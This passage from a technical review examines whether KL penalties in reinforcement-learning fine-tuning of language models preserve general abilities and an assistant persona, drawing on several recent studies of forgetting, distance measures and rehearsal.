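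The budgets are also hard to compare because the same number of tokens can cause very different amounts of change in SFT and RL. SFT trains the model to copy every token, whereas a long RL response earns a single reward. The largest budget, 800,000 tokens, equals about 39 responses of the maximum length in DAPO's training.

### RL runs with and without the penalty

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a chat model that accepts images, on 20,000 problems, with and without a KL penalty. They do not state the penalty's coefficient. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the starting model scored 57.8%, the run with the penalty 60.5% and the run without it 64.1%. On MathVerse, a similar test, the scores were 35.0%, 37.5% and 38.9%, in the same order.

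The run without the penalty learned faster, but its MathVista score later declined while the run with the penalty kept improving. The run without the penalty also did consistently worse on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues attribute both problems to forgetting as the model moves away from the reference model. The 64.1% score appears to be the highest reached during training, so it does not reflect the later decline.

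The study's general benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU, use questions about images to test whether the model kept its knowledge. They don't measure its manner, but the result is still relevant to persona because the penalty preserved something the reward didn't measure.

Hong and colleagues then weakened the penalty where it seemed to hinder learning most. For each problem, let *d* be the share of sampled responses that are wrong. The penalty on a correct response then has the weight

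$$\beta\,\big(1-e^{\,e(d-1)}\big),$$

while wrong responses keep the full β. With eight responses, the penalty on the correct ones is at 91% of its usual strength if one of the eight is wrong, at 74% if half are wrong, and at 29% if only one is right. This raised MathVista to 66.1%, above both earlier runs. The cost of the penalty in accuracy therefore seems to come largely from holding back rare correct answers. For persona this is a mixed result, because an unusual voice that accompanies such an answer also escapes most of the penalty.

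In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the penalty much less useful. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across the tasks the model hadn't trained on, a mathematics test and two safety tests (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest).

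GRPO produced similar combinations of learning and forgetting with β at 0.05 and at zero in nearly every case. The penalty wasn't too weak to matter, since 0.05 is fifty times the value used to train R1-Zero. The exception was Llama trained on IFEval, where removing the penalty changed the result. IFEval trains how a model responds to requests more directly than the other two tasks do, so this exception deserves more attention than one in arithmetic would. The forgetting score also averages the safety tests with the others, so a loss of caution might not show up in it.

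Chen and colleagues also tested chat quality with AlpacaEval. The scores are the percentages of comparisons that each model wins against GPT-4:

| Model | Before training | After SFT on IFEval, MMLU, Countdown | After GRPO on IFEval, MMLU, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.6 | 23.5, 11.6, 0.0 | 43.1, 41.2, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.5 | 22.5, 19.9, 0.4 | 35.2, 36.0, 34.6 |

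SFT on Countdown solutions from a larger Llama model almost destroyed the trained model's ability to hold a good conversation, while GRPO on the same puzzle left it nearly intact. This is good evidence that RL from a chat model can preserve its chat quality. It doesn't show that the KL penalty is unnecessary for preserving it, because Chen and colleagues describe training their RL runs with β = 0.05 and compare β values only on forgetting.

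The two studies' results differ on how much the penalty preserves. The size of the disagreement is unclear because the studies use different models, tasks and measures, and Hong and colleagues don't report the numbers behind their general benchmark comparison in their text. In TMax, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward. The penalty may have more effect in runs that are unstable or long enough to decline.

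### Why RL may stay close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL is inherently biased toward solutions near the starting model. They trained dozens of models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with different settings and either GRPO without a KL penalty or SFT. They then compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of earlier abilities. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

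The proposed explanation is that RL samples responses from the model itself and makes the correct ones more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, each update moves the model toward its current policy restricted to correct responses, which is the nearest policy that is always right. SFT moves the model toward whatever distribution its examples came from, which may be far away even if the answers are equally good.

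Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a simple network trained on images of digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any label with the right parity as correct. One SFT run labeled all even digits 0 and all odd digits 1, while RL let the network use any correct label. The network forgot less about clothing with RL than with this SFT run. But when SFT used the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted, it forgot even less than with RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the distribution the network learned, which SFT could also teach it.

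They also checked whether RL benefits from learning from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't use. On the chemistry questions, a version of RL trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method trained on both right and wrong examples behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the SFT data. SFT on correct responses from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch removed most of it.

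The theory does not determine which of the many perfectly accurate policies training reaches when β is zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL without a penalty converges to the one nearest the starting model. If those conditions hold, the mixture of voices would be the same as with a very small β.

The proof requires the family of policies to have a regular geometry, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also requires each update to fit its target exactly, or the errors across all updates to add up to a finite total, whereas ordinary training takes one small step towards each target.

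The small steps can matter a great deal for persona. Take the earlier example, in which the assistant voice is right 50% of the time and bare working 70%. Suppose each voice has just one right and one wrong response, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each of the four. A small gradient step raises the score of a correct response in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one gains faster. When accuracy reaches 99%, the results are:

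| Start | Assistant share before training | After small steps without a penalty | Nearest always-correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 90% | 98% | 87% |
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 15% |

In this toy model, training without a penalty exaggerates the habits of the starting model. The assistant voice becomes more common when training starts from the chat model, even though it is the less accurate of the two voices, and nearly disappears when training starts from the base model. A real network shares its parameters between responses and samples only a few of them, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over. But the calculation shows that staying on-policy doesn't by itself preserve the original mixture of voices, and that dropping the penalty could make the choice of starting model matter more.

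### When a starting model has separate parts to protect

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation for why RL forgets less than SFT. They model old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, and training moves the policy to cover the new one. SFT corresponds to minimizing KL(target || policy), and RL corresponds to minimizing KL(policy || target).

If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task. RL then forgets slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.64. If the policy starts with two bell curves, RL moves the one nearer the new task and leaves the other almost unchanged. SFT shifts probability from the old curve to the target and loses 0.12 of the overlap.

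If a chat model talks to people in one way and solves equations in another, it resembles the second case, and RL could change how it solves equations without changing its conversation. If it uses the same voice for both, it is closer to the first case, and a change in one would change the other. The simulation doesn't show which case applies to a real model, but the AlpacaEval results suggest that the two were separate enough in the study's chat models for short training on puzzles to leave conversation alone.

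The protection against forgetting also has a limit. When Chen and colleagues placed the new task further from the policy's nearest curve, RL began to cause forgetting too. Zero RL often has to move the model far from its starting point, as DAPO's run did. Results from chat models that already solve many of their training problems may therefore underestimate forgetting in such runs.

### How well distance predicts forgetting

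Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law that the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. In the digit experiment, a curve fitted to this divergence, with the original model first, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). With the trained model first it accounted for 93%, and measures based on the weights or activations accounted for 34% to 58%.

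The 96% figure applies only to the small image network. For the language models it was 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in their estimates of distance and accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between distance and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across two of their models, three tasks and three training methods, so a straight line would explain 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had smaller distances and less forgetting than SFT, as the law predicts. Among the SFT runs, however, a larger distance sometimes came with less forgetting. On MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points at a distance of 39.3 when it trained on its own earlier responses, but 28.9 points at a distance of 48.4 when it trained on another model's.

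Comparing distances across tasks is even less reliable. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points after SFT on MMLU at a distance of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown at a distance of 34.9. Long puzzle solutions can produce a large total distance without much effect on anything else. A developer can use the distance to compare runs on one task, but a fixed limit for all tasks would make little sense.

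### From forgetting to persona

A model's persona can change even if the model forgets nothing. Most of the older benchmarks in these studies have right answers, and a model that becomes colder, vainer or more talkative may answer them just as well. In *Objective Matters*, for example, SFT raised Dark Triad scores while most of the general test scores stayed stable. AlpacaEval and the safety tests come closest to measuring persona, but a judge may score two quite different manners equally, so a stable AlpacaEval score doesn't show that the model's manner is the same.

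A related weakness of the distance measure is that averaging can hide a large change on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks who the model is, and on those prompts the share of answers as an assistant falls from 90% to 1%. The KL divergence on such a prompt, with the original model as the first argument, is 3.8 nats, but the average over all thousand prompts is only 0.004 if nothing else changes. The proposed law measures distance only on the new task, so if that task is mathematics, a complete change in how the model describes itself would leave the distance at zero.

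Shenfeld and colleagues see it as an advantage that their measure needs no data from older tasks, since nobody can list everything a model could already do. That is a fair point about general abilities, but developers know many of the prompts relevant to persona, such as questions about identity, requests for advice and harmful requests, and can measure the change on them directly.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, which are unrelated to the training task. Their score is close to 1 when the paragraphs keep the same neighbors in the model's internal representations after training. It was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT to the same accuracy. This is encouraging for RL, but the score measures how a model processes encyclopedia text, while a persona shows in what the model writes.

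The runs were also short. Shenfeld and colleagues trained for one epoch and Chen and colleagues for two. If the batch size in Chen and colleagues' study counts prompts, their Countdown run had about 310 updates, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The decline that Hong and colleagues saw without a penalty came later in training, so short runs could miss a similar one. The language models in these RL runs had at most 8 billion parameters, and all started as chat models, so the experiments don't test what happens to the assistant-like habits that a base model picked up in pretraining.

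Kini and colleagues measured large KL distances, but from a chat model that was probably not the starting point of the RL, so their measurements don't fill this gap.

### The direction of the penalty

Li and colleagues compared training with no KL penalty, with the usual penalty, which puts the policy first in the KL divergence, and with a penalty that puts the reference first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL database queries on problems from the BIRD dataset, then tested it on BIRD, a second SQL dataset called Spider, and mathematics. Their main measure was whether at least one of several attempts was right, which favors models that have several ways to solve a problem.

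| Run | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8–64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| No penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Policy first | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Reference first | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |

On BIRD, both penalties preserved more variety than training without a penalty. Outside the training data, the usual penalty gave no benefit on Spider and did worse than no penalty on mathematics. The penalty that puts the reference model first in the KL divergence kept the mathematics score at its original level. These results are evidence against the assumption that a penalty on the training task will also protect behavior elsewhere.

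Li and colleagues' finding about solution styles, mentioned earlier, comes from a separate test that is closer to persona. They prepared a model that could write SQL solutions in five recognizable styles, trained it with RL, and sampled 32 responses to each question. Only the KL penalty with the reference model as its first argument preserved much of the variety. Style here means how a solution opens, which is much narrower than a persona, but it can vary between correct answers.

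But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the reference-first method also splits the training problems by difficulty. For Llama, it applies only the penalty to problems that the starting model solved in at least six of eight attempts, and only the reward to harder ones. The penalty also uses only correct responses that the reference model wrote before training began, so minimizing it amounts to SFT on those responses. Li and colleagues call this rehearsal.

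Whether the responses come from the current policy or the original model may matter more than the KL formula. If the policy-first run used GRPO's usual estimator, its gradient already behaved like that of a reference-first KL, but only on responses sampled from the current policy. Rehearsal uses examples from the original model, so it can bring back a style that has almost vanished from the current policy's samples.

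Rehearsal can also be too strong. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the penalty to all 8,958 problems, accuracy over 16 attempts rose to 76.6% on BIRD and 90.3% on Spider, but accuracy on a single BIRD attempt fell to 57.4%, lower than in the run without a penalty. Rehearsing only the 692 problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts was enough for most of the benefit, with accuracy over 16 attempts of 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider, and 61.4% on a single BIRD attempt.

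The study also includes mathematics training from two kinds of starting model, with and without the usual penalty. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests, again with several attempts at each problem:

| Starting model | Before RL | No penalty | Policy first | Effect of adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (chat) | 55.06 | 51.80 | 49.64 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 65.39 | 67.71 | 68.01 | +0.3 |

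This experiment has the right design to test whether the penalty matters more when training starts from a chat model, but it can't settle the question. The models come from different families, and Qwen2.5-Math had already seen question-and-answer data in pretraining. Much of the difference for Llama also comes from AIME 2025, where the score fell from 26.7% to 16.7%, a change of three problems out of 30. The experiment also measures variety in solving mathematics, which could fall while the assistant's manner stays the same.

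Rehearsal may protect a persona more directly than penalizing drift on mathematics. Before training, a developer could collect the chat model's answers to questions about identity, requests for advice and harmful requests, then rehearse them during reasoning RL. The penalty would then apply to the prompts on which the persona shows, and the reference model wouldn't have to stay in memory. Reflection did something similar when it trained Beam to match a conversational teacher on questions about identity. A base model has no assistant persona to rehearse, so the developer would first have to choose one and write the examples.
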